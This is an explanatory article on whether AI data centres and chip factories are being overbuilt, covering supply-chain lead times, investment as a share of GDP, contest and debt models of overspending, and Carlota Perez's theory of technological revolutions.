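# Overbuild risk in AI data centres and chip capacity

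## The AI build-out, its supply chain and the overbuild question

The AI build-out is the construction of data centres, power supply and chip factories for training and running artificial intelligence models. It sped up after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and US investment in data centres tripled over the next three years, according to McKinsey's *The AI boom hasn't revived US investment (yet)*. The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the biggest cloud and data-centre networks. In October 2026 four of them, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, expected their combined capital expenditure (capex), or spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, machines and chips, to reach $720–740 billion for the year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) calculated that total from the companies' guidance, and it includes some spending that has little to do with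 AI, such as Amazon's warehouses.

Investors have funded infrastructure on a comparable scale before. Canal, railway and telecom companies all built more than their customers would pay for, and many of their backers lost their money. The overbuild question is whether AI companies are doing the same. An overbuild exists when owners cannot sell their capacity at a price that covers its full cost, which can happen while demand is still growing.

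### Following a dollar through the supply chain

When a business pays an AI lab such as OpenAI or Anthropic to use a model, the lab spends much of that money on computing. It mostly rents this computing from a hyperscaler or a neocloud. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, that rent out AI chips and usually borrow to buy them. Labs rent partly because lenders would hesitate to finance data centres for them alone. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, the Columbia Business School professor Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) describes labs as getting access to infrastructure through the hyperscalers' balance sheets and credit standing. Google and Meta instead run their own models in their own data centres.

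A hyperscaler has to recover the cost of both the data centre and the equipment inside it. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt training campus, which uses about as much electricity as 170,000 average US households, costs $8.2 billion. About 68% of that goes on IT equipment, 27% on the data centre itself and 5% on extra power infrastructure. Google reported a similar split for the third quarter of 2026, with 65% of its technical spending going on servers and networking gear.

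Most of those 68 cents goes on servers built around GPUs, the processors that do most AI computation. Nvidia designs most of these GPUs but owns no chip factory, so it pays Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) to make them. TSMC is the largest of the foundries, companies that manufacture chips designed by other firms. They make the chips on silicon discs called wafers and measure their capacity in wafers per month. The GPUs also need fast memory, which Nvidia buys from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC and the memory makers buy their tools from a small group of equipment makers that includes ASML, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA.

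Payment flows in that order, but the capacity has to be built first. By the time a customer spends the dollar, ASML has shipped its machine, TSMC has processed the wafer and the hyperscaler has paid for the server. Every company in the chain therefore has to guess demand as far ahead as its own lead time.

| Link in the chain | What it sells | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| AI lab | Subscriptions and metered use of models | Days, if it has computing to spare |
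| Hyperscaler or neocloud | Rented computing | Months for servers, up to about three years for a new data centre, sometimes longer for power |
| Chip designer | GPUs and complete racks | Months, if the foundry has wafers free |
| Foundry or memory maker | Finished chips | Two to three years for a new fab (chip factory) |
| Equipment maker | Chip-making machines | A year or more for the most complex |

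A fab that TSMC approves in December 2026 will start to supply customers around the end of 2028 or during 2029. TSMC has to approve it without knowing what GPUs will rent for by then.

Delays in one part of the supply chain also strand investment in others. Microsoft cut its 2026 capex guidance by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a Telegraph report that Microsoft had pulled out as lead customer of a planned data centre in Loughton, England, where the grid may not deliver power until the 2030s.

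Analysts disagree about which part of the supply chain will limit the build-out most. In a March 2026 draft of the same paper, Van Nieuwerburgh named electricity as the binding constraint in many places, with grid connections and permits taking several years. Dylan Patel, a chip-industry analyst, expects ASML to be the main limit on AI computing by 2030. In a May 2026 podcast interview, published by The Transcript Desk as *Gavin Baker on Orbital Compute, TSMC, and Frontier Models*, the investor Gavin Baker thought that the power shortage would begin to ease in 2027 or 2028 but that wafers would stay scarce. He also warned against treating the usual lead times as fixed, saying that most companies take three years to build a data centre but Elon Musk built one in 122 days.

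### Overbuild and asset-price bubbles

Discussions of AI spending often use the word "bubble" for both overbuild, which is an excess of physical capacity, and an asset-price bubble, in which investors pay far more for shares or bonds than later earnings justify. The two often occur together, as they did in telecoms in 2000, but either can occur alone.

Memory makers had an overbuild without a bubble in 2022 and 2023. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron had expanded during the pandemic, phone and computer makers then cut their orders, and prices fell so far that all three lost money on memory for much of 2023. Investors had never bid the shares up to extravagant levels, and Baker recalled memory companies trading at about five times earnings at the peak of the previous cycle. Quantum computing was the reverse case, since Baker regarded its shares in 2024 and 2025 as a plain bubble. Quantum companies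 had sold few machines and built little, so a collapse in their shares would cost investors money but leave almost no idle plant.

An AI bust could damage the economy in more than one way. Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute, a US think tank, distinguishes the effect of share prices on household wealth, and so on consumer spending, from the effect of capex on demand for components, construction and labour. He thought the stock market looked "bubbly", but that alone is not evidence of whether the data centres will earn enough to justify their cost.

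Revenue is the test of whether AI infrastructure is overbuilt. Brown (2026), in *AI's never-before-seen capital grab*, reports Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that the infrastructure would have to bring in $3.7 trillion a year within six years, roughly 9% of US GDP, to earn a 10% return. AI revenue could grow several times over and still fall short, so an overbuild can happen even in a growing market. Van Nieuwerburgh told reporters in September 2026 that he expected oversupply and a price collapse, as in every real estate cycle. He has not called the boom a bubble, which makes sense if overbuilding and a bubble are treated as separate conditions.

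### The build-out as a share of GDP

A chart that circulated in October 2026 ranked the AI build-out above earlier American investment booms. In the version Parekh published on 19 October, investment in electrification was 0.5% of US GDP, internet and telecom 1.1%, the railways 2.2% and AI 3.6%. The numbers come from a paper Van Nieuwerburgh presented at the Brookings Institution in September and an interview he gave Brookings on 8 October. Parekh's chart labels them "peak investment", but they are averages over many years, and the AI figure is a projection for 2025 to 2032.

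The projection depends on how much of the announced construction goes ahead. In the central case, reported in EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026), developers bring 183 gigawatts of new US capacity into operation by 2032, finish another 117 later and never complete 227. Installed capacity was about 50 gigawatts at the start of 2026, so it would more than quadruple by 2032 even with more than two-fifths of the pipeline never built. The brokerage Bernstein judged in October that only about 35% of the planned pipeline was credible. Van Nieuwerburgh has a similar share in operation by 2032, but if Bernstein is right and the two are counting similar projects, most of the money he adds for later completions would drop out of the projection.

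His own figures changed a good deal between drafts. The table shows them alongside a ranking from *Just how much are we spending on AI?* by the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz (2025). Tunguz divided each boom's peak-year spending by that year's GDP.

| Boom | Van Nieuwerburgh, March 2026 draft (average) | Van Nieuwerburgh, September–October 2026 (average) | Tunguz, November 2025 (one year) |
|---|---|---|---|
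| Canals | – | 0.7% | – |
| Electrification | 1.1% (1905–25) | 0.5% | – |
| Telecom and fibre | 0.8% (1996–2003) | 1.1% (1996–2003) | 1.2% (2000) |
| Interstate highways | 1.6% (1956–73) | 1.1% | 2.0% (1964) |
| Railways | 2.4% (1865–90) | 2.2% (1870–90) | 6.0% (1870) |
| AI | 2.8% (2025–32, projected) | 3.6% (2025–32, projected) | 1.6% (2024) |

Electrification and telecom swap places between the two drafts, and AI's figure rises by 0.8 points in six months. Using a single peak year instead of an average moves the railways from second place to a lead of almost four to one. Advisor Perspectives (2025) reported similar results in October 2025, with AI at 1.2–1.3% of GDP, telecom at 1% and railways at 6%.

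The GDP forecast matters less. Van Nieuwerburgh said in the October interview that nominal growth of 5% a year would bring the AI share down to about 3.5%. Real growth of 4% would bring it to about 3%. The Chinese journalist Xu (2026) published the interview in translation in *The Largest Investment Wave in History*.

The comparison depends heavily on which spending is counted. Van Nieuwerburgh acknowledged that the historical estimates are calculated on different bases, that railway investment passed 4% of GDP in some years, and that his railway figure excludes locomotives and rolling stock. The AI figure includes chips, the closest equivalent to rolling stock in a data centre. Chips account for most of the spending on IT equipment, which makes up two-thirds of the AI total. Without IT equipment, AI investment falls to about 1.2% of GDP, roughly half the railway average.

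Money already committed gives a firmer comparison. The four hyperscalers' 2026 guidance is a little over 2% of US GDP, which is roughly $32 trillion. That share is about the same as the railways' twenty-year average and a third of their peak, as Tunguz measures it. Even this overstates AI's share of the US economy, because the companies also build abroad. Federal Reserve economists (2026) warn that every source of data on AI investment has problems of attribution and scope. Epoch AI, a research group, tries to exclude foreign spending by combining US statistics on data-centre construction and on computer purchases above their earlier trend with its own estimate for networking equipment. Vanguard, the fund manager, compares how far each boom's share of GDP rose from its starting point. By that measure, AI has risen about 1.1 percentage points in under four years, generally faster than the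 four earlier cycles Vanguard charts.

The AI build-out is larger than the telecom boom by every one of these methods that compares the two directly. Whether it has overtaken the railways depends on which years and equipment are counted. Spending as a share of GDP can show how much revenue the builders will need, but not whether customers will provide it.

### Baker's argument

In Invest Like the Best's *Gavin Baker* (2026), a podcast episode dated 20 May, Baker, the chief investment officer of Atreides Management, argued that this boom might not end as earlier ones did. He first conceded that every foundational technology has produced a bubble, citing canals, railways and the work of the economist Carlota Perez, and that on that record investors should expect another. In his account, investors correctly see that the technology is important, the sceptics disappear, and the money that pours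 in pays for construction until supply exceeds demand. The crash that follows is worse when debt has funded the construction.

Baker's main reason for hope was the shortage of wafers, whose supply TSMC controls. He reckoned that if TSMC expanded as fast as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants, Nvidia could sell $2 trillion of GPUs in 2026 or 2027, perhaps $3 trillion, and the industry would eventually overbuild. Huang can only press TSMC for more because, by Baker's account, the two companies have never had a contract and rely on informal agreements. Baker therefore said TSMC's capacity decisions were the one thing he would watch to tell whether there was a bubble.

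His other two reasons are differences between this boom and the one that ended in 2000. Operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before capex, was still paying for the vast majority of the build-out. "Every GPU" was running at 100% utilisation, whereas 99% of the fibre in the earlier boom had sat unused.

Cash funding and fully used GPUs were the conditions in May 2026, and they can change in less time than it takes to build a fab. By September, Van Nieuwerburgh was projecting that in 2026 the combined capex of the five biggest spenders would exceed their operating cash flow for the first time. Of the argument's points, only the wafer limit applies to the years when today's orders will arrive.

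Baker also uses "bubble" for both overbuilding and inflated share prices. By limiting wafers, TSMC could cap the number of chips anyone can install and so prevent an overbuild, but this wouldn't hold down share prices, and scarcity may well push them up. In The Transcript Desk's text, Baker himself describes the weakest suppliers' shares soaring because everything is sold out, and chip-equipment makers trading at 40 times annualised earnings.

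He also doubted that TSMC's restraint would last. Chip buyers had begun to approach Intel and Samsung, and he expected one of the two to expand more aggressively and force the others to follow. He hoped for a narrow outcome in which TSMC expands enough to keep either rival from taking well over 30% of the market while wafers remain scarce. He named Terafab, a very large US chip factory that Musk's SpaceX is planning with Intel's help, as another unknown.

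Baker has a financial interest in the build-out continuing. His firm was a venture investor in the AI chip maker Cerebras, and he has backed Astera Labs, which makes chips that connect processors inside data centres, since one of its early funding rounds.

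## Why competing firms build too much capacity

Fabs and data centres take so long to build that firms can end up with too much capacity just by expecting growth to continue. Competition leads them to build even more, because a firm that builds less than its rivals risks losing customers to them.

### Ordering ahead of demand

Suppose an industry can supply 100 units of computing and customers use all 100. Demand has doubled every year, and new capacity takes three years to build. Firms that expect the doubling to continue will order enough to have 800 units in year three. Demand doubles in the first year but grows by only 50% in the second and 30% in the third, reaching 390 units. Customers then use 49% of the industry's capacity, even though demand has almost quadrupled.

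The excess is worse in year four. At the end of year one, the firms have just seen demand double again, so they order enough to have 1,600 units by year four. They notice the slowdown only at the end of year two, when construction is already under way. If demand grows by another 30%, to 507 units, customers use 32% of that capacity. Firms can cancel some orders, but that moves much of the loss to their suppliers.

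The gap between capacity and demand depends on how wrong the forecast is and how far ahead firms have to make it. If firms expect demand to grow at an annual rate f and it grows at g, then after a lead time of L years customers use a share ((1 + g) / (1 + f))^L of the capacity. The table applies this formula to firms that expect demand to double every year.

| Actual growth per year | One-year lead time | Two-year lead time | Three-year lead time |
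|---|---|---|---|
| 120% | Demand exceeds capacity by 10% | Exceeds it by 21% | Exceeds it by 33% |
| 80% | 90% in use | 81% | 73% |
| 50% | 75% in use | 56% | 42% |
| 30% | 65% in use | 42% | 27% |

A company that buys servers a year ahead can tolerate growth of 80% when it expected 100%. For a foundry with a three-year lead time, the same mistake leaves more than a quarter of its new capacity idle. Firms can also underestimate growth, and the top row shows the kind of shortage that chip buyers complained of in 2026.

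Shorter lead times help only if the slowdown shows up before firms have to order. In the original example, a two-year lead time changes nothing, because firms order for year three at the end of year one, when demand is still doubling. With a one-year lead time, they order after seeing growth drop to 50%, so they build 450 units and customers use 87% of them.

A slowdown affects suppliers of new capacity first, because their sales depend on how much demand rises, not on its level. If customers start with 100 units of computing capacity and need 100 more in year one, 100 in year two and 90 in year three, a chip designer that had planned for 100, 200 and 400 would see its sales fall in year three, even though the use of computing grew by 30% that year.

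Shortages make the forecasts less reliable. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (Wang and Chen, 2026) points out that customers may order twice what they need while chips are scarce, which gives suppliers revenue that disappears once supply catches up. The Bank for International Settlements' *Annual Economic Report 2026* notes that firms also respond to shortages of power and chips by signing long contracts for future capacity, which leave them more exposed if demand falls short of expectations.

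Owners with idle capacity can cut prices until customers take all of it. How much revenue this brings in depends on the price elasticity of demand, or how strongly sales respond to price. Suppose each of the 800 units costs $1 a year to own and run, and customers would rent 390 of them at $1 each. With an elasticity of 1, owners have to cut the price to 49 cents to fill every unit, and they take in $390 against costs of $800. With an elasticity of 2, the price falls to 70 cents and revenue rises to $559. With an elasticity of 0.5, the price falls to 24 cents and revenue drops to $190. Owners lose money in all three cases even though every unit is in use, so full utilisation does not rule out an overbuild.

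A supplier can prevent this by refusing part of the order. If foundries had agreed to only half the new capacity firms wanted by year three, the industry would have had 450 units and used 87% of them. Baker hopes TSMC will have this effect.

### Why no firm cuts back alone

Better forecasting would solve the timing problem, but firms that compete for the same market can overspend even when they forecast it correctly. In the standard model of such a contest, which the economist Gordon Tullock set out in 1980, n firms spend money to win a prize worth V, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. A firm that spends x when the whole industry spends X can expect a profit of V·x/X − x. Each firm adds spending until its last dollar raises its expected winnings by one dollar. If the firms are identical, each spends V(n−1)/n², so the industry spends V(n−1)/n.

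If four firms compete for a $100 billion prize and each spends $18.75 billion, the industry spends $75 billion, and each firm has a 25% chance of winning and an expected profit of $6.25 billion. If all four halved their spending, their chances would stay the same and each firm's expected profit would rise to $15.6 billion. But a firm that halved its spending alone would cut its chance of winning to 14% and its expected profit to $4.9 billion, so no firm gains by cutting first.

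Total spending rises with the number of competitors. Two firms together spend half the value of the prize, and ten spend 90% of it. The industry still makes money if the prize is as large as the firms expected, so a contest alone does not produce an overbuild, but more competitors leave less room for error. Four firms together lose money if the prize is more than 25% smaller than expected, and ten firms together lose money if it is more than 10% smaller.

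*Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* (2026) models a firm's choice of how much to spend on improving its AI much like a student's choice of how much education to buy. Under a wide range of assumptions, firms spend as much as they can. Investment then depends more on how much money investors and lenders will provide than on the expected return.

All of this applies to AI only if a small lead wins a large share of the market. The estimates in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) suggest that it does. A lab level with its rivals has a 27% share, which rises to 46% if the lab moves 0.3 standard deviations ahead in capability and drops to 14% if it falls the same distance behind. When its rivals keep pace, a lab does better by jumping ahead or falling back than by matching them.

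The same estimates imply that leads don't last. The lead changes eight to twelve times a year when new models are cheap to release, and two or three times when releases cost several times as much. Labs would then be spending heavily on an advantage that lasts only months. A commentary in the Stanford Economic Review (2026) argues that the entry of low-cost competitors such as the Chinese lab DeepSeek could shorten the winner's period of high profits and so reduce the reward for investing. Their entry could also make the incumbents race harder.

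### The BIS model of the AI race

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a BIS working paper published in July, models the AI boom as a contest in which firms compete for a few dominant positions and can commit money early to get a head start. They pay for part of their investment with debt and by taking stakes in one another. Their hardware is specialised, so few buyers outside the industry would want it.

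Having several winners reduces spending, though not by much. Derek Clark and Christian Riis analysed contests with more than one prize in a 1996 paper that Rungcharoenkitkul cites. Splitting the $100 billion prize into two $50 billion prizes lowers the four firms' total spending from $75 billion to about $58 billion.

Rungcharoenkitkul chose the model's parameters to fit data from company accounts and disclosed deals. In the baseline, which Rungcharoenkitkul describes as conservative, firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount, meaning the amount that would bring society the largest return after costs. The ratio rises to about three where demand is less elastic, and the price example above suggests why. If lower prices attract few new customers, a firm's extra capacity mostly takes sales from its rivals, and the industry gains little from it.

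Debt makes a bust more likely in two ways. James Brander and Tracy Lewis showed in a 1986 paper that it encourages firms to invest more, because shareholders keep the gains if a bet succeeds while lenders bear part of the loss if it fails. Debt also forces firms to sell assets when revenue disappoints, because they still have to make their payments.

Committing early also raises the risk of overbuilding, because firms must forecast demand further ahead. In the timing example, a firm that waited until the end of year two would have ordered far less. A firm racing its competitors has to order before it can learn whether growth is slowing, so competition has much the same effect as a longer lead time.

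Forced sales spread the losses to firms that might otherwise have survived. Suppose two neoclouds each own GPUs worth $100 billion, and one owes $80 billion while the other owes $60 billion. Disappointing revenue cuts the value of each company's GPUs by a quarter, to $75 billion. The first company can't cover its debt, so its lenders sell its chips. The most likely buyers are other AI companies, which are also short of cash because of weak revenue, so the sale pushes prices down by another quarter. The second company's GPUs are now worth $56 billion, less than it owes, so it fails too.

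Losses can also spread through circular financing, in which a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that then buys from it. A cloud provider that owns part of an AI lab loses both a customer and an investment if the lab fails. In a network analysis, Rungcharoenkitkul finds that one firm's failure can spread through such links, especially when a few firms sit at the centre of the network. *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes Zhang Tao, the BIS representative for Asia and the Pacific, as saying a correction could unwind faster than past banking crises. Hedge funds and private credit funds provide much of the money, and regulators watch them less closely than banks.

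The BIS used the model in its annual report to compare a future in which AI brings in all the revenue that firms expect with one in which its productivity is half as high and some of the financing unwinds. The exercise covers total AI capex of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion between 2025 and 2030, which includes Jensen Huang's projection of $3–4 trillion. As competition drives capex up, the industry's surplus (revenue minus capex and debt service) shrinks, and it can turn negative if AI disappoints. The report compares the AI boom with the canal and railway manias and the dotcom boom, all of which ended in recession, but Lichtenberg notes that the BIS does not call it a bubble.

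The model gives a reason to expect excessive investment and an estimate of its size, but it can't show that an overbuild is under way, because no one can observe the efficient level of investment. The estimate also doubles when the assumption about demand changes. Firms that invest 1.5 times the efficient amount may still cover their costs if revenue is strong, as the four firms in the simple contest do. The ratio therefore doesn't mean that a third of the data centres will stand empty, and it doesn't predict when a bust might come.

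Two of the model's inputs are also open to doubt. Rungcharoenkitkul assumes that the winners will take most of the market, while the annual report attributes the race partly to a *perception* that they will. If firms keep overtaking one another, they may be overestimating the prize, and the losses would be larger. The calibration relies on disclosed deals, but the BIS itself says that AI companies disclose the terms of their deals poorly.

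### Looking for the excess in market data

Wang and Chen proposed a five-part test to find more direct evidence of a bubble. They would first measure each company's exposure to AI, then compare its market price with an estimate of its value based on expected cash flows. They would also check whether prices are accelerating the way they do in bubbles, and whether publicity and new share issues are growing faster than earnings. Finally, they would check whether AI revenue covers three annual costs: the capex divided by the asset's useful life, the running costs, and a return on the capital.

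Only the capex test is directly relevant to overbuilding, since the price tests are for detecting asset-price bubbles. Take a $10 billion data centre that lasts five years, costs $1 billion a year to run and must earn a 10% return on the money invested. It needs $4 billion of revenue a year. If its owner sells 49% of the planned capacity at the planned price, its revenue is less than $2 billion a year.

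Wang and Chen describe these tests for others to carry out but did not run them, and their verdict comes from reviewing existing evidence up to May 2026. They concluded that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They saw the greatest risk in private AI labs with very high valuations, software companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects. They considered the largest listed suppliers better supported, and their leading example was Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $75.2 billion in a single quarter. That revenue shows that customers are buying chips, but the return on those purchases is in doubt.

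Two other papers did run price tests and reached different results. In *Is There an AI Bubble?*, Sarkar and Wells (2026) tested how each day's share price relates to the previous day's for 12 companies, including Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft. A coefficient of 1 means the price wanders at random, and a coefficient above 1 means it grows explosively. They adjusted for changes in volatility, because a turbulent period can look like a bubble in the usual test. They found signs of exuberance across the group, strongest in the current cycle for Alphabet and TSMC. Nvidia's explosive period ran from January to August 2024.

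By contrast, a standard version of the test in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (2026) found no explosive period in the Nasdaq index between 2020 and 2025, though it did find one from November 1999 to March 2000, the last months of the dotcom boom. The two results are compatible, since a few companies' shares can soar without the whole index doing the same. But a share price can also grow explosively because profits do, and none of these tests can distinguish that from a bubble. TSMC's shares rose from about $64 in October 2022 to over $300 in December 2025, which is weak evidence about whether it is building too many fabs.

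### Whether a larger prize would justify the spending

The companies buying the capacity say they worry more about having too little than too much. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting. Mark Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the greater risk for Meta. According to R&D World (2026), a company that underinvests while its rivals don't can fall behind on capacity, talent and customers.

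This may well be true for each company, but it also explains why the industry would build too much. In inventory theory, if being one unit short costs u and having one unit idle costs o, a firm should build enough to meet demand with a probability of u/(u + o). A firm that considers a shortage four times as costly as idle capacity should therefore build enough to meet demand 80% of the time, which will usually leave some capacity idle. If it thinks demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 300 and 900 units, it will build 780. If demand turns out to be 600, the midpoint of that range, customers will use 77% of the capacity.

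Much of the cost of a computing shortage falls only on the hyperscaler that runs short. It loses customers, but if a rival has room to serve them, the economy loses very little. When every company builds spare capacity to avoid losing the same customers, the industry builds capacity for them several times over.

A better defence of heavy spending is that the market for AI could be enormous. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, more computing power allows more tasks to be automated, which leads to sustained growth in output. If AI comes to do a large share of all work, even several trillion dollars of capital spending might look small. But the model also makes it more expensive to expand quickly, so a large market does not by itself justify building as fast as possible.

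A larger prize doesn't necessarily make the contest safer, because firms that expect a bigger prize spend more to win it. In the simple contest, four firms together spend 75% of the prize they expect, so their margin for error is 25% whether that prize is $100 billion or $10 trillion. They are safe only if AI brings in at least about as much as they expected when they placed their orders.

The prize is also smaller than the total benefit of AI, because it includes only what sellers can keep. Wang and Chen warn that productivity gains may go to customers instead. The annual report cites studies that, in Lichtenberg's summary, found AI cuts task times by 20–50%, but competition between labs could pass most of that value on through lower prices.

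Gains to customers make the build-out more worthwhile for society but less so for investors. Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt showed in 1992 that private firms can do too much research because they take profits from rivals, or too little because they don't capture all the benefits. A model that gave more weight to the benefits for users would raise the efficient level of investment and lower Rungcharoenkitkul's ratio. In *The AI Investment Cycle*, Goswami (2026) goes further and calls the build-out a "productive bubble", arguing that investment far ahead of revenue is neither unusual nor necessarily a disaster.

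## Carlota Perez's theory of technological revolutions

The idea of a productive bubble draws heavily on the work of Carlota Perez, the British-Venezuelan economic historian whom Baker cited. Her book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* came out in 2002, while investors were still absorbing their losses from the dotcom crash. Perez argued that such crashes are a normal stage in the spread of a major technology, and that the internet's most productive years could still lie ahead.

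### Five revolutions since the 1770s

Perez defines a technological revolution as a cluster of related technologies that changes the whole economy and drives decades of growth. It usually includes a cheap input that almost every industry can use, such as coal, steel, oil or microchips. It also includes a new infrastructure that makes it much faster and cheaper to move goods, people or information. In a 2021 summary of the book in his newsletter Stratechery, technology analyst Ben Thompson lists the event that Perez uses to mark the start of each revolution. The table adds the infrastructure and the years in which the book places the turning point, the crisis halfway through.

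| Revolution | Opening event | New infrastructure | Turning point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution | Arkwright's mill at Cromford, 1771 | Canals, turnpike roads | 1793–97 |
| Steam and railways | Test of the Rocket locomotive, 1829 | Railways, telegraph | 1848–50 |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | Carnegie's steel plant in Pittsburgh, 1875 | Steamship routes, transcontinental railways, electrical networks | 1893–95 |
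| Oil, cars and mass production | First Ford Model T, 1908 | Motor roads, airports, universal electricity | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the US |
| Information and telecommunications | Intel's microprocessor, 1971 | Digital networks, the internet | From 2001 |

The opening events are between 33 and 63 years apart. Each revolution begins while the previous one is still running down.

### From frenzy to golden age

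Perez divides each revolution into an installation period and a deployment period, each lasting two or three decades. Installation begins with irruption, when the new technology enters an economy whose older industries have few new customers left. Those industries still earn large profits but have few good places to invest them, so some of the money goes to companies building the new technology. Frenzy follows once those companies' early returns have attracted many more investors.

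Control of investment passes from financial capital to production capital between installation and deployment. Financial capital is wealth held as money or paper assets, which its owners can move wherever returns look best. Production capital belongs to companies that make and sell things and have committed money, staff and expertise to particular products. Financiers lead installation because they have less to protect and are quicker to back an untried technology. Producers lead deployment because they know how to run and expand a business.

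During the frenzy, investors can profit from rising share prices long before a railway or cable carries any traffic. They keep funding construction past the point where fares or call charges could pay for it. Perez's investors overspend because they no longer judge assets by their expected earnings, whereas firms in the contest model overspend to take customers from one another.

Perez names two imbalances that end the frenzy. Share prices rise far above the value of the businesses behind them. The boom also concentrates income among the rich, so the new industries can produce far more than most households can afford to buy.

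The crash wipes out the paper gains, and the recession after it makes voters angry enough for governments to act. Perez thinks the technology can't be broadly used until they do, because governments must regulate finance and help create mass demand. In a podcast interview she shared in March 2019, she used the 1930s as her example. Mass-production technology was ready, but companies held back because too few people could afford its products. After the Second World War, governments encouraged suburban housing and built welfare states, and workers bought houses, cars and electrical appliances.

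Perez calls this phase synergy, or the golden age. Maturity follows, when markets fill up and companies again accumulate more money than they can profitably invest. A golden age need not be pleasant. Perez points out that Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union also used mass production, and Thompson suggests that China's use of digital surveillance could be a similar synergy.

### Perez's own view of AI

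Perez regards AI as part of the information revolution rather than a new one. In March 2019 she compared the present to the 1930s and wrote that the information revolution had been through two frenzies without reaching a golden age. Her fullest statement on AI, *What Is AI's Place in History?* (Perez 2024), describes it as a possible third leap in that revolution, which began with the microprocessor and accelerated when the US government handed the internet to private companies. AI depends on the microprocessor and the internet, and like them it mechanises mental work.

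Perez compares AI to plastics, which spread through almost every industry from the 1930s but belonged to the revolution that oil and mass production had already started. She also treats electricity as one branch of the steel revolution, because engineers could not have built generators or long-distance cables without cheap steel.

Steel is a more awkward precedent because Bessemer steel appeared in the 1860s, in the middle of the railway age, and became the basis of the next revolution once producers had cut its cost. Perez accepts that AI could likewise prepare the way for a sixth revolution, perhaps one that combines AI with biotechnology and new materials.

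Perez thinks the classification determines what governments should do. Early in a revolution the state should leave investors free to experiment, but past the midpoint it has to direct the technology. In 2024 she wanted governments to regulate finance and subsidise green investment. Lebdioui (2025), who interviewed her for the journal *Development and Change*, reports that she is writing a sequel about how government, business and civil society bring about golden ages.

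In an August 2025 quotation on her website, Carlota Perez says that crashes have marked every cycle of innovation and that the present one is "no different". The same month, the Financial Times columnist John Thornhill drew on her work to argue in The Irish Times that history gives investors good reason to be nervous (*Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI*, 2025).

### What the theory implies for the AI boom

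The journalist John Battelle used Perez's terms to frame the question in *Is AI the “Big Bang” or Merely a “Turning Point”?* (Battelle Media, 2025). A big bang is the event that starts a technological revolution, such as the microprocessor's arrival in 1971.

If AI has started a sixth technological revolution, the present boom looks like its frenzy phase. Data centres and power plants would be the new infrastructure, and investors would probably build too many of them. Most of the benefit would come after a crash, under institutions that do not yet exist.

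AI is hard to fit to this pattern because it reached its frenzy so quickly. The microprocessor came 29 years before the dotcom crash. If ChatGPT was the opening event, AI took less than four years. Even counting from 2012, when neural networks decisively beat other methods at recognising images, it took only 14. Thompson notes that several smaller bubbles occurred between 1971 and 2000, and the AI boom could be a similar one. In that case, a crash in the next few years would not be the turning point, and a larger overbuild might follow in the 2030s or 2040s.

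If AI belongs to the information revolution, the outlook depends on how far along that revolution is. Thompson argued in 2021 that the dotcom crash was the turning point, that the following two decades were the golden age and that the industry had reached maturity. Perez describes mature companies as having plenty of cash and few places to invest it, which fitted the largest technology firms well at the time. On this reading, AI gave those firms somewhere to invest, and because they are production capital, the theory gives less reason to expect them to build far beyond demand.

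Perez, by contrast, thinks the turning point has never ended. On her view, another crash is quite possible, but it might not bring the reforms she considers necessary, since the crashes of 2000 and 2008 did not.

The funding only partly fits Perez's account of a frenzy, in which she expects financiers to fund the build-out. In May 2026 the hyperscalers, which are established producers, were still paying for most of it from operating cash flow. Van Nieuwerburgh projects that the biggest spenders' capex will exceed their operating cash flow this year, which would bring the boom closer to Perez's pattern.

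AI share prices may already be turning. Krugman (2026), in *Pop! Goes the Bubble*, wrote on 23 November that AI shares had plunged and that investors had begun to take warnings of a bubble much more seriously. He was a little less confident than he had been about housing in 2005, because AI is so new. A fall in share prices could end a frenzy, but Perez's turning point also involves a recession and new institutions.

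### The argument that bubbles leave lasting benefits

Thompson now calls the AI boom a bubble and expects it to end in a recession and many bankruptcies, but he still thinks it could be worth having. In *The Benefits of Bubbles*, published on Stratechery in November 2025, he compares OpenAI's $1.4 trillion of infrastructure deals with its reported revenue of $13 billion. His precedent for a useful bubble is the telecom boom, whose bankrupt builders left fibre that later internet companies could use almost for free.

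Bankruptcy can make infrastructure cheap. Suppose a network costs $100 billion and its owner needs $10 billion a year, after running costs, for a 10% return. If the owner fails and a new one buys the network for $10 billion, the new owner needs only $1 billion a year for the same return. It can then charge far less, and customers can try uses that were too expensive before.

The original investors paid for that discount, but the country still used $100 billion of labour and materials. The bubble was worthwhile only if people gained more from the network than those resources would have produced elsewhere. That is more plausible if the network lasts for decades and nobody would have built it without the bubble.

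Thompson adds an argument from *Boom*, a 2024 book by Byrne Hobart and Tobias Huber. Hobart and Huber think bubbles are most useful when investors expect the future to be radically different, because one group's spending then makes another's less risky. Internet service providers made online shops a better investment, the shops encouraged businesses that relied on advertising, and those businesses produced free content that made internet access easier to sell. Competition also produced lasting inventions. In 1999, while trying to beat Netscape, Microsoft released a browser feature that let a web page update without reloading, which helped make office software on the web possible.

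For AI, Thompson worries about the chips, which most hyperscalers write off over five years. He is more hopeful about fabs and electricity generation. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, expects the company's sites and power infrastructure to last 15 to 20 years. But IT equipment makes up about two-thirds of the cost of Van Nieuwerburgh's model campus, so most of the money goes on the part Thompson expects to have the least lasting value.

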